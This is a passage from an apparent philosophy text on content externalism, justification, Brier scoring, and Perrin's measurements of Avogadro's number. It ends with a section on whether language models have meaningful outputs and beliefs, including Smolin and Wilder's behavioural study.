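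Davidson could answer that the interpreter need only consider her exactly as she is. But then the argument assumes that her beliefs have the contents this interpreter would assign them, and a sceptic has no reason to agree. Davidson later said that the case was better made without an omniscient interpreter. He relied instead on the claim that, in the simplest cases, a belief is about whatever usually causes it.

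This claim explains a great deal, but it is less comforting than it seems. It suggests that a brain that has always been in a vat has mostly true beliefs about the machine, which would not reassure people who worry that they are brains in vats. It is also unclear how to count beliefs. Anna presumably believes that 2 is less than 3, that 2 is less than 4, and so on without end, so most of her beliefs could be true even if she were wrong about everything she has ever argued over.

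### How a belief can be false

If a belief is about whatever causes it, it seems that no belief could be false. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) illustrates it with a brain state that occurs when a person sees a dog, and sometimes when she sees a horse in bad light. We want to say that in the second case she has mistaken a horse for a dog. But if content depends only on causes, perhaps the state represents "a dog, or a horse in bad light", and she has made no mistake. This is the diarist's problem again, since whatever produces the state counts as right.

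Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske tried to explain mental representation through biological function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped our ancestors survive. A heart that stops pumping still has that function but fails to perform it. On their view, a mental state likewise represents what it has the function of indicating, or of helping the creature respond to, and it misrepresents when it fails to perform that function.

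The standard example is a frog that flicks out its tongue at small dark things moving past. It also snaps at lead pellets that an experimenter rolls by. Flies and pellets cause the same state in its brain. But that state helped the frog's ancestors survive by guiding their tongues to flies, so when a pellet causes it, the frog misrepresents the pellet as a fly.

This is an advance because it explains error without relying on the frog's own judgment of its performance. But it doesn't settle exactly what the frog represents. Millikan considers what had to be present for the frog's response to benefit it, which suggests that the state represents food. Someone who considers what the state reliably indicated might say that it represents small dark moving things, in which case the frog represents the pellet correctly but gets no food. Fodor objected that appealing to natural selection can't settle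 which description is correct, since nearly all the small dark moving things in the ponds where frogs evolved were flies.

Beliefs about stars and theorems raise another problem, since it is unlikely that anyone's ancestors survived because of them. Supporters of the approach reply that mental states can acquire functions through learning as well as evolution. When a child calls a horse a "dog", people correct her, and those corrections help give her later thoughts the function of responding to dogs.

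Davidson gave the best-known objection in 1987. He imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally creating an exact copy of him, which walks to his house and greets his friends. This "Swampman" has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so none of its states has a function of the required kind. On this view, it would have no beliefs even though it behaves just as Davidson does, which many people find hard to believe.

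Davidson himself thought that Swampman couldn't *recognise* Davidson's friends, since it had never met them, and that the sounds it made meant nothing. On Nicholas Shea's more moderate position, as Landau and Keren describe it, Swampman has no settled content at first but acquires some as it deals with its surroundings and learns from success and failure. That may be right, but it is hard to accept that when Swampman first steps out of the way of a car, it has no thought about the car.

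Most people want to say that both Swampman and Anna have thoughts. A theory that relies only on history can't easily allow this for Swampman, who has normal surroundings but no history. A theory that relies only on present surroundings gives the wrong result for Anna, whose recently moved brain has a normal history but abnormal surroundings. This suggests that either history or surroundings can be enough for thought, or that something inside the thinker contributes more than externalists allow.

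### What the two Oscars have in common

Internalists hold that the contents of thoughts depend only on what is inside the person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* notes that they typically call such contents "narrow". Their best evidence is how Oscar and his double behave. When thirsty, each reaches for the glass in front of him, and it would be strange if these actions had different psychological explanations merely because the liquids differ.

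One way to describe their shared narrow content is as a rule that takes surroundings and gives an ordinary content. For the thought that each expresses by saying "there is water in this glass", the rule gives:

- on Earth: there is H2O in this glass;
- on Twin Earth: there is XYZ in this glass.

"It is raining" works similarly, since Anna and the man in Cairo follow the same rule but end up with different contents. John Searle gave another account, on which each Oscar means by "water" whatever is the same liquid as the one causing *this* experience. Because their experiences are separate events, the men can refer to different liquids even though everything that determines their meaning is in their heads. *Where After All Are the Meanings?* defends this view against Putnam. *Thoughts on Twin Earth* also holds that meanings are in the head in several senses, and suggests that the experiment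 loses force if an act of thinking is partly identified by what it actually refers to. The two Oscars would then be performing different mental acts. That description is reasonable, but an externalist could accept it, because the liquid is still what makes the acts different.

Internalists also have an argument from self-knowledge. If Oscar's thoughts depend on chemistry, he would seem to need a chemist to tell him what he is thinking. Externalists usually reply that when he thinks "I am thinking about water", this thought uses the same concept as the thought it describes, so he gets the content right automatically. But Michael McKinsey argued in 1991 that Oscar could then prove from his armchair that water exists, which is absurd. Oscar would know without looking that he is thinking about water, and he would know by philosophy that only someone in a world with water could do so. The second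 premise is the weak point. Putnam required contact either with water or with things in terms of which one could describe it, and a chemist in a dry world might describe H2O without ever having encountered any.

Narrow content weakens the opening objection to Ben. If the lifelong brain in a vat shares something with Anna that counts as content, then not every detached thought is empty. Even without narrow content, the brain might be able to wonder whether anything besides itself exists, since that seems to require very few concepts. So step 2 is too strong, though it is plausible for thoughts about particular substances, such as water, and for many concepts that people adopt from others.

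This is not enough for Ben. A rule that maps surroundings to contents is neither true nor false until we specify the surroundings, and then whether Oscar is right depends on the liquid in the glass. On Searle's version, Oscar's belief is also true or false of a liquid. If the lifelong brain in a vat concludes that nothing exists besides itself, it is wrong, because the vat exists.

### From content to truth

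The astronomer's belief is about a star partly because light from the star reached her or someone who taught her. This partly explains how a belief can be linked to something independent of the mind, but beliefs about theorems need another explanation because theorems don't emit light. It also means that Ben can't assume a thought could lose this link and remain the same thought.

But none of these arguments shows that the astronomer's star is larger than the Sun. Contact with stars lets her have beliefs about them, including false ones. Even Davidson, who makes the strongest claim, allows that any particular belief may be mistaken. Anna's belief was about rain because she had spent years seeing rain and talking about it, so the water from her neighbour's hose couldn't make it true.

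## How a belief can be tested against the world

Anna found out about the hose by opening her front door and seeing a dry road. Ben could say that looking gave her only experiences and another belief, and that she never compared any of these with the street itself. If he is right, it isn't obvious how she could learn anything about the weather by opening the door.

### Reasons and experience

Davidson accepts much of Ben's description. He writes in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief". He considers a man who has the sensation of seeing a green light flash. Other people who know about the sensation can infer that there is probably a green light. But the man can use it as a reason only if he is aware of it, and this awareness is a further belief. If he believed he had no such sensation, it is hard to see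 how the sensation could justify his belief in the light. Davidson concludes that sensations cause beliefs but do not justify them.

He makes a similar point about ravens. Philosophers say that a black raven is evidence that all ravens are black, but a raven nobody has noticed gives nobody a reason to believe anything. To have the evidence, a person must believe that there is a black raven here and have a good reason for believing it. If the reason for a belief must always be another belief, the reasons either go on forever or go round in a circle.

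Davidson grants that people do experiments and discover that some of their beliefs are false. Like Russell, he also grants that beliefs can fit together without being true. He thinks a belief's fit with a person's other beliefs counts in its favour only because most of those beliefs must be true, which he argues separately. He doesn't infer that reality is a construct of thought, and he later regretted calling his view a coherence theory.

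According to *Experience and Rational External Constraint*, John McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994) criticises Davidson for failing to make room for a connection between our worldviews and reality. If experience only causes beliefs, the sight of the dry road changed Anna's mind in the way a pill might have, without giving her any reason for her new belief.

McDowell agrees with Davidson that a bare sensation can't be a reason, but he argues that experience already has the same kind of content as belief. Anna sees *that the road is dry*, and this can support her belief because it has the same content. In *Experiencing the World*, McDowell describes experience as "taking in the world". Such an experience is still different from a belief. In a well-known illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured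 them and believes they are equal.

Davidson could answer that the person with the ruler gives the look of the lines no weight, so an appearance becomes a reason only when someone accepts it, and by then it is a belief. But a reason can be outweighed and still be a reason. McDowell also seems closer to how people justify their beliefs. If someone asks Anna why she thinks the road is dry, she says she can see that it is, and she doesn't mention a belief about her sensations. Davidson also can't rule out experiences as reasons merely because they are causes, since he holds that reasons are causes too. He has to show that experiences have no content, and the lines that look unequal suggest that they do.

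The same lines show that McDowell hasn't removed Ben's worry. People sometimes take in the world and sometimes only seem to, so Anna needs some reason to think she usually takes it in.

### Epistemic circularity

Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and someone else wants to check. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) considers several ways to do this. The other person could look, but would then be relying on perception to test perception. They could set up a camera, but somebody would have to look at the photographs. Even if ecology were advanced enough to predict where each goldfinch will be, as astronomers worked out where Neptune was before anyone had seen it, people would have built that science on observations.

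Less direct arguments for trusting our senses run into the same difficulty. Relying on the senses lets us predict and control events, and different observers usually agree about what is in front of them. These facts seem to favour perception, but we find out whether a prediction came true by looking, and whether other people agree with us by listening to them.

The simplest argument for perception is its track record:

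1. On one occasion someone formed a perceptual belief, and it was true.
2. On another occasion someone formed a perceptual belief, and it was true. (And so on through a large sample, in which, say, 97% of the beliefs are true.)
3. So perception is reliable.

Whoever gives this argument has used perception to find out which beliefs were true. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. It is not as bad as arguing "*p*, therefore *p*", because the conclusion doesn't appear among the premises. He calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability must use premises from that source, and he thinks it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic. He doesn't claim to have proved this, and he leaves open whether an argument like Descartes's, which uses no observations, might succeed. Plantinga thinks Alston gets about as close to showing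 that perception is basic as philosophers ever get to establishing anything important.

Alston concludes that a person can use perceptual beliefs to justify believing that perception is reliable. Suppose that Anna is justified in believing the road is dry if it looks dry to her and she has no reason to doubt it. Then she doesn't have to prove first that her eyes are reliable. She can infer that they are from many such beliefs, and the inference can justify her. It won't persuade someone who really doubts all perception, because that person won't accept the premises. Anna also can't give reasons for every belief she uses. She can support any one belief as fully as she likes, but in doing so she relies on other beliefs that she hasn't yet supported.

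A bad source might pass the same test. Suppose Ben trusts a crystal ball and checks what it tells him by consulting it again. Its record will be perfect. Alston can reply that Ben wasn't justified in believing the ball to begin with, so these checks can't justify his trust in it. That is correct if the ball is unreliable, but Ben's argument has the same form as Anna's and will seem just as good to him. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* concludes that letting circular arguments justify their conclusions has worse consequences than Alston thought. Anna does have one advantage over Ben, because her senses can contradict each other. When a stick in a pond looks bent but feels straight, she learns that one of her senses has misled her. Ben can never learn this about the ball because he checks it only against itself.

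### Reliable processes

Alston's defence works only if people can be justified without first showing that they are. Reliabilism explains how this might be possible. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposes that a belief's justification depends on how reliably the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation tend to produce errors, while perception, memory and good reasoning usually don't. A man who thinks he has seen a mountain goat is better justified if he saw it clearly from thirty yards than if he glimpsed it from far away, because beliefs formed at thirty yards are more often true.

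Goldman doesn't require perfect reliability, so a justified belief can be false, as Anna's was. He requires reasoning to be only *conditionally* reliable, which means that it usually leads to true conclusions when it starts from true beliefs. A person can also be justified without being able to say why. If Anna once read good evidence that Lincoln was born in 1809 and has since forgotten where, she is still justified in believing it.

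One of Goldman's own examples is a problem for the simple version. Jones's parents, whom he has good reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia at seven and that his memories of that year are invented. Jones ignores them and goes on believing his memories, which are in fact accurate. Memory is a reliable process, but Jones doesn't seem justified in believing what he remembers. Goldman therefore adds that a belief is justified only if the person had no other reliable process available that would have led him to give it up. Jones fails this condition because he could have considered what his parents said.

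Laurence BonJour published a harder case in 1980. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence that such a power is possible or that he has it. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York, and he is right. Many philosophers deny that Norman is justified. Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, counts this among the three most important problems for Goldman, because it indicates that reliability is not sufficient for justification. Goldman's extra condition may help, since Norman might well drop a belief that had come to him from nowhere if he thought about it. But a small child who has never considered whether her eyes are reliable is presumably justified in believing what she sees, and nothing said so far distinguishes her from Norman. Perhaps it matters that she can touch what she sees and ask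 her mother about it, whereas Norman has never checked his clairvoyance against anything.

There is also the question of which process counts, now called the generality problem. When Anna looked at her wet window, she formed her belief in several ways at once. The percentages here are invented:

| Description of the process | Beliefs that are true |
|---|---|
| Forming a belief by using her eyes | 97% |
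| Inferring rain from water on a window | 90% |
| Inferring rain from water on this window while the neighbour is gardening | 20% |
| Doing exactly what she did at that moment | 0% |

All four descriptions are correct, but they lead to different verdicts on whether she was justified. Goldman saw the problem in 1979 and remarked that a type of process narrow enough to occur only once will be either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. He suggested that people ordinarily have broad types in mind, perhaps types that apply to beliefs with any content. This excludes the process of believing whatever the Pope says, but it also seems to exclude inferring rain from wet windows, the description most people would choose for Anna.

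Each percentage would be a fact about how often people were right, whoever chose to calculate it, so the generality problem doesn't make reliability subjective, as Ben may want to say it does. The problem shows only that reliabilists haven't yet explained which of these facts makes a belief justified.

### Tracking the truth

One way to avoid percentages is to ask what would have happened in this particular case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* calls this kind of reliability local, as opposed to the global reliability of a process across many of its uses. Robert Nozick gave the best-known account in 1981. For him, a person S knows that *p* when:

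1. *p* is true;
2. S believes that *p*;
3. if *p* were not true, S would not believe it;
4. if *p* were true, S would believe it.

Nozick's condition 4 requires that S would still believe *p* if things had been slightly different and *p* had still been true, so it is not redundant.

Suppose it really is raining this time, but the neighbour's hose is also spraying the window. Anna looks at the wet glass and correctly believes that it is raining. But the hose would have wet the glass anyway, so she would have believed this even without the rain. She therefore fails condition 3 and doesn't know that it is raining. If she goes outside and feels drops from a grey sky, she meets the condition, because she would have felt no drops on a dry day.

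Nozick had to add that the believer uses the same method whether the belief is true or false. He imagines a grandmother who can see that her grandson is well when he visits. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe he was well. Yet she does know that he is well, because she can see him.

These conditions have some strange results. In an example of Saul Kripke's, a man drives through countryside full of fake barn fronts, which nobody can paint red. He stops in front of a real red barn. If there had been no red barn there, he would not have believed there was one. But if there had been no barn there, he might well have seen a fake of another colour and taken it for a barn. Nozick's account therefore implies that he knows he is looking at a red barn but does not know he is looking at a barn. This is a serious objection to the account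 as a definition of knowledge. Condition 3 may still describe something we want from a test, because Anna cannot learn anything about the weather from a test that would have given her the same answer whatever the weather.

### Scoring forecasts

When a forecaster says that there is a 70% chance of rain, nobody can call her simply right or wrong the next day. But people can score her over many days. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier published a method in 1950. In its simplest form, we write 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't, subtract this from the forecast, square the result and take the average over all the days:

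Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Suppose two people forecast the weather for 100 days, and it rains on 50 of them.

- Dora says 50% every day. She is off by 0.5 each time, so she scores 0.5² = **0.25**.
- Emil says 90% on 50 days, and it rains on 45 of these. On the other 50 days he says 10%, and it rains on 5. On 90 days he is off by 0.1 and on 10 days by 0.9, so he scores (90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81) / 100 = **0.09**.

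Both forecasters are calibrated, which means that their stated confidence agrees with how often it rains. Rain falls on half the days when Dora says 50%, and on nine tenths of the days when Emil says 90%. But anyone who knows the local climate could do as well as Dora without ever looking at the sky, while Emil can tell the wet days from the dry ones. For calibrated forecasters, the score separates these two things neatly:

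score = *b*(1 − *b*) − average of (forecast − *b*)²,

where *b* is the overall frequency of rain, here 0.5. The first part is 0.25 for both of them. Dora never departs from 0.5, so she has nothing to subtract. Emil always departs from it by 0.4, so he subtracts 0.16 and gets 0.09.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best, by their own lights, if they report the probability they really believe. If Dora's real probability is *p* and she reports *q*, she can expect to score

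*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The expected penalty is smallest when *q* equals *p*. If she thinks rain is 70% likely, her expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for pretending to be certain. Without the squaring, the penalties would be 0.42 and 0.30, so she would do better by exaggerating.

Emil's forecasts are as much facts about Emil as Anna's beliefs are facts about Anna. Suppose he had said 10% whenever he actually said 90%, and 90% whenever he actually said 10%. He would have been just as confident, but his score would have been 0.73 instead of 0.09. The difference comes entirely from when it rained. Somebody has to read a rain gauge to work out the score, so this test doesn't get anyone outside Alston's circle, but that person need not be Emil or know what he predicted.

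### Why inconsistent confidence costs accuracy

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Suppose Anna has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. Her credences are incoherent because the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1. Frank Ramsey and others argued that people with incoherent credences will accept bets that lose them money whatever happens. But losing money is a practical problem, and someone might wonder what it has to do with truth.

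James Joyce (the philosopher, not the novelist) gave a different argument in 1998, which relies only on accuracy. Add up the squared errors of Anna's two credences and compare them with those of someone who has 0.5 for each:

| | It rains | It doesn't rain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for rain, 0.6 for no rain | 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 | 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 |
| 0.5 for rain, 0.5 for no rain | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |

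Anna can work out tonight, without knowing anything about meteorology, that she could have been more accurate whatever the weather does. If her credences were coherent, no other credences would be more accurate in both cases. For example, moving from 0.5 for rain and 0.5 for no rain to 0.6 and 0.4 improves the total to 0.32 if it rains, but worsens it to 0.72 if it doesn't.

Joyce's theorem generalises this to any measure of inaccuracy that meets certain conditions. If a set of credences breaks the laws of probability, some set that obeys them is more accurate by that measure, however the world turns out.

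Patrick Maher objected in 2002 that Joyce's conditions exclude reasonable measures. If we add up the errors without squaring them, Anna's total is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and the total for 0.5 and 0.5 is also 1. No coherent pair beats hers in both cases. Joyce can reply that we should reject this measure because people can score better on it by exaggerating. But he is then assuming that it's reasonable to have a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in no rain, and that a good measure shouldn't push people away from those credences. A critic might say that this already favours credences that obey the laws of probability. So the argument works for anyone who accepts squared error or another proper rule, but it's less clear that it should persuade anyone else.

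Even if Joyce is right, coherence can't replace checking beliefs against the world. Someone in the middle of the Sahara who is 99% sure every day that it will rain, and 1% sure that it won't, is coherent but will get a terrible Brier score.

### Perrin and Avogadro's number

Rain gauges are easy to read, but nobody in 1900 could see a molecule. Physicists and chemists used Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole (a standard amount of a substance), although some of them doubted that molecules existed. Starting in 1908, the French physicist Jean Perrin measured the number in several ways.

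In one experiment he used tiny grains of a yellow resin in water. Grains at the bottom of the liquid are more crowded than grains higher up, much as air is denser at sea level than on a mountain. If the grains behave like very large molecules, the number at height *h* should be

*n*(*h*) = *n*(0) × e^(−*wNh*/*RT*),

where *w* is the weight of a grain less the water's buoyancy, *R* is the gas constant, *T* is the temperature and *N* is Avogadro's number. Perrin counted the grains through a microscope. In one run their number fell by about half with every 0.03 millimetres of height. He had measured everything else in the equation, so he could solve it for *N*.

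Other methods did not involve resin. One divides the electric charge needed to deposit a mole of silver by the charge of a single electron. Another counts the particles that radium gives off and measures the volume of helium gas they form. By 1913 Perrin could list more than a dozen results, nearly all between 6 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³. The modern value is about 6.02 × 10²³.

The agreement matters because these methods could easily have disagreed. If Perrin had misjudged the weight of his grains, his first result would have been wrong, but nobody's measurement of helium would have been affected. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a faulty method has a one in ten chance of giving a result in the same range as another's by luck. Then two further faulty methods have a one in a hundred chance of both matching the first, provided that they don't share a fault. When Ben consults his crystal ball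 twice, the two answers share every fault, so he learns nothing from their agreement.

Independent methods therefore get us out of the narrowest circle, in which a method is the only evidence for itself, but not out of Alston's wider one, since Perrin had to trust his eyes at the microscope and read what other people wrote about radium. The methods also shared the assumption that matter comes in countable pieces, but that need not make their results empty. *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* (van Fraassen, 2008) explains why, using the simple law that pressure times volume equals a constant *R* times temperature. Pressure, volume and temperature readings of 2, 3 and 30 give *R* = 0.2, as do readings of 3, 1 and 15. If the last temperature had been 11, *R* would have been about 0.27, and no single value could have fitted both sets. People have to assume the law to calculate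 *R*, but the readings could still have refuted it.

Realists usually take Perrin's results to show that molecules exist, because otherwise it would be an astonishing coincidence that so many methods of counting them gave nearly the same number. Van Fraassen thinks this misrepresents what Perrin achieved. On his account, people must be able to determine the values of a good theory's quantities by measurement, using the theory's own equations, and different measurements must agree. He calls this "empirical grounding". Newton's followers had done it for mass and force, which their opponents dismissed as occult qualities, and Perrin did it for the atomic theory. A scientist can value this success, and prefer the theory because of it, without believing the theory is true.

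Van Fraassen also points out that Perrin treated molecules as perfectly hard and perfectly elastic balls, which is a contradiction, and that research on the structure of the atom was already replacing this picture. So it would have been odd to conclude that the theory as it stood was true. A realist will say that scientists came to believe in molecules, and in roughly how many there are, and treated the hard balls as an approximation. Van Fraassen answers that the bare claim that matter has an atomic structure is not informative enough to test on its own. Perrin certainly needed more than that claim to get his number. But the methods used different extra assumptions, and their agreement seems to support what they had in common more than the details of any one of them.

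Van Fraassen, whom philosophers of science call an anti-realist, does not tie truth to evidence. He accepts that the claim about molecules is true or false whether or not anyone can tell, and denies only that science has to settle it. For Peirce, truth amounts to the kind of agreement investigators reach when they start from different places and arrive at the same value, as they did with the speed of light, so he could have said without hesitation that there are molecules. None of these readings helps Ben, because Perrin couldn't have made the results from the grains and the helium agree by being sure that they would.

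### Claims with no agreed outcome

To score a forecast, someone has to record whether the event happened, as a 1 or a 0. Nobody can do this for the claim that Socrates sneezed on his last night, because the evidence is gone. We could score a historian on other questions, such as who wrote an anonymous letter, when new documents later settle them. A good score would be some reason to trust her about Socrates if she reaches both conclusions by the same process. But deciding whether the process is the same raises the generality problem again, and the two cases look less alike the longer the evidence has been gone.

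Moral claims are harder to test. Suppose Clara is 80% confident that it is wrong to eat animals. Investigators can test many of the beliefs behind her view, such as beliefs about whether fish feel pain or what farms do to chickens. But people who agreed on all of these could still disagree about whether eating animals is wrong, and no measurement would settle it. Scoring her confidence against majority opinion would only test how well she knew what other people thought. By that method, an ancient Athenian who was 95% confident that slavery is permissible would have earned a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0025, because most Athenians agreed with him.

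The same goes for most of the philosophical claims in dispute here, including subjectivism itself. People can still show by argument that a position is inconsistent or relies on circular reasoning, but there is no later outcome against which to score it.

Joyce's argument doesn't depend on knowing the outcome, but it does depend on which outcomes are possible. If Clara is 60% confident that eating animals is wrong and 60% confident that it isn't, the argument shows that she would be more accurate with 50% for each, whichever claim is true. But she may suspect that moral claims are neither true nor false, which adds a third case, in which both claims count as 0. Credences of 30% for each claim have a total squared error of 0.58 if either claim is true, but only 0.18 if neither is. Credences of 50% have a total of 0.50 in all three cases, so they aren't more accurate than 30% in every case,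 and no other pair is either. Clara therefore has to decide whether there is a moral fact to be right about before she can use the argument to choose between these credences.

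## Whether AI systems have beliefs that can be true or false

Suppose a doctor types a patient's details into a chatbot and asks whether the patient has kidney disease, and the chatbot answers that he probably doesn't. A colleague who gave this answer would have a belief about the patient, and the state of his kidneys would make it true or false. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The chatbot's answer might express a belief too, or it might be only a string of words that the doctor takes to be about her patient.

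### Words without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the chatbot's answer means nothing at all:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. So the words that language models produce have no meaning.

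Hattiangadi and Schoubye support premise 1 with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they take her to mean the sporting kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call what she said false. Her listeners' interpretation would have made it true, so her own intention must help to determine what she said. They extend the point to all words, because any sound or mark could have meant something else. A speaker doesn't need to think about any of this. It is enough that she has a concept that corresponds to the animal and explains why she says "bat".

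Premise 2 is based on how the models work. A model splits text into tokens (short strings of characters) and replaces each one with a number. "Bat" gets the same number in a text about caves as in a text about cricket. The model then calculates which token is likely to come next. The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in the numbers shows that they stand for words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a model has any beliefs, they are about which tokens tend to occur together.

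This is the weaker premise. Although "bat" starts with the same number everywhere, the network combines it with information from the surrounding tokens, so its later internal states can differ between texts about caves and texts about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that we can interpret those states in endless ways too. But the same is true of the activity in Sita's brain, and whatever rules out the strange interpretations in her case might do so for a model. Training a system to predict tokens also doesn't settle what it comes to represent, just as a student who studies only to pass an exam may still learn some chemistry.

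### Borrowed reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, had already defended the opposite view by appealing to content externalism. In an example adapted from their work, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false. Yet when she repeats the claim, she says something false *about Peano*, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model can acquire the name in the same way. Its training text consists of words that people have used to refer to things, and this history may be enough to connect the model's words to the world.

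Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. He isn't referring to the emperor, because to borrow a name's reference he must intend to use it as other people do. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention must be very slight, since most speakers couldn't describe it, and that they know of no clear argument that models can't have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think they have given that argument in premise 2. They add that a general intention to talk as others do wouldn't settle which kind of bat Sita meant.

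Their answer to externalism is therefore only as good as premise 2. But externalism also has a gap. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that inherited histories may explain how a model's words are connected to earlier human uses, but objects that this leaves something underdescribed. Such a history doesn't show that the model believes anything. A photocopy of a book keeps the author's meaning although the copier has no beliefs, and Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explore the idea that a model's outputs might have a derived meaning of this kind. Those outputs could then be false without the model having a false belief, just as a printed railway timetable can be wrong about the trains without having made a mistake.

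Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn from chatbots, and say that readers give the outputs an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot outputs that bats can, she naturally takes "bat" to mean the animal. She can then check the sentence, as she understands it, against the world. So even if the argument is sound, a chatbot's answers can still be wrong in the way that matters to the doctor.

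### Belief as what predicts behaviour

Interpretationism is the view that a system has a belief if we can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it is rational and has that belief. Lederman and Mahowald illustrate it with a woman buying coffee. We could try to explain the purchase by describing her cells, but this would be far more complicated than saying she wants coffee, and it wouldn't predict enough extra about what she would do in other circumstances to justify the added complexity. By contrast, we gain nothing by saying a falling stone wants to reach the ground, because gravity already predicts its fall.

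*AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this view to language agents, programs that use a language model to choose actions. Researchers gave one such agent the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. What it did next makes sense if we attribute to it a desire to hold the party and beliefs about how to arrange one.

If interpretationism is right, facts about tokens can't establish premise 2 by themselves, because a system that behaves as if it has intentions has them. Swampman would also have beliefs from its first moment, despite having no history. Many philosophers think this view attributes beliefs too readily. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that finds each of its replies in a gigantic list of sensible conversations. We could predict its replies by supposing it had beliefs, but few people think it would have any. An interpretationist can accept that the machine has beliefs, or add the requirement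 that the right kind of internal process produce a believer's behavior.

### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, take the second course. They propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state of a model represents a belief:

- accuracy: the state generally matches the truth;
- coherence: it respects logic and the laws of probability;
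- uniformity: the same kind of state marks claims as true whether they are about cities or medicines;
- use: the model's behaviour depends on the state in a way that fits its content.

A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures inside a network to be roughly coherent, so coherence alone isn't enough for a state to count as a belief. Uniformity would let researchers find a model's beliefs on new subjects. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) emphasise the standard of use in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. A researcher may be able to tell from a model's internal states whether a sentence is true even if the model doesn't use those states in its answers, just as tree rings carry information about past rainfall that the tree doesn't act on. Later researchers responded to this criticism by altering such states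 and checking whether the outputs changed accordingly.

Accuracy doesn't seem to belong on this list of requirements for belief, because people can have false beliefs. Othello, for example, wrongly believed that Desdemona was unfaithful. If every belief had to be accurate, no model could be mistaken in what it believes.

Accuracy makes more sense as a requirement on a model's beliefs as a whole than on each one. Davidson argued that a mistake is possible only against a background of true beliefs, and researchers face a practical version of his interpreter's problem. They have to distinguish a state that marks a sentence as true from one that marks it as common in the training text or popular with readers. Checking the state against easy questions, such as whether Paris is in France, helps with this. But if they always choose the state that best matches the truth, they will find accurate "beliefs"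 even in a model that treats many falsehoods as facts. So accuracy can help researchers locate a model's beliefs, but it shouldn't decide whether the model believes a particular claim.

### Sixteen questions about each patient

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the interpretationist idea without looking inside the models. They gave nine models 500 cases of each of three kinds:

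- Kidney disease: the model reads a real patient's profile from a US health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- Werewolf: in this game, players try to work out who among them secretly belongs to the werewolves. The model reads the game so far from one innocent player's position, and the unknown is whether another player is a werewolf.
- Social science: the model reads about a survey experiment, and the unknown is which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

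They asked 16 questions about each case. Three asked how likely the unknown was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, and 12 of these came in matching sets. For example, a model had to decide whether to screen a patient:

- if the probability of disease was at least 10%;
- if missing a sick patient was 9 times as bad as screening a healthy one.

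It also had to decide whether to accept a bet that won 9 points if the patient was sick and lost 1 point if he wasn't. Someone who only wants the best average result should say yes to all three whenever she thinks the probability that the patient is sick is above 10%.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that one hidden number, *z*, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpreted *z* as the model's degree of belief, and related it to each decision by

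logit(chance of answering yes) = *a* + *b* × logit(*z*),

where logit(*x*) is the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*), and *a* and *b* are constants fitted for each question. They required *b* to be positive, so that more confidence always makes "yes" more likely. With *a* = 4.4 and *b* = 2, for instance, a model would switch from "no" to "yes" at about 10%. It would recommend screening about 94% of the time if *z* were 0.3, but only 7% of the time if *z* were 0.03.

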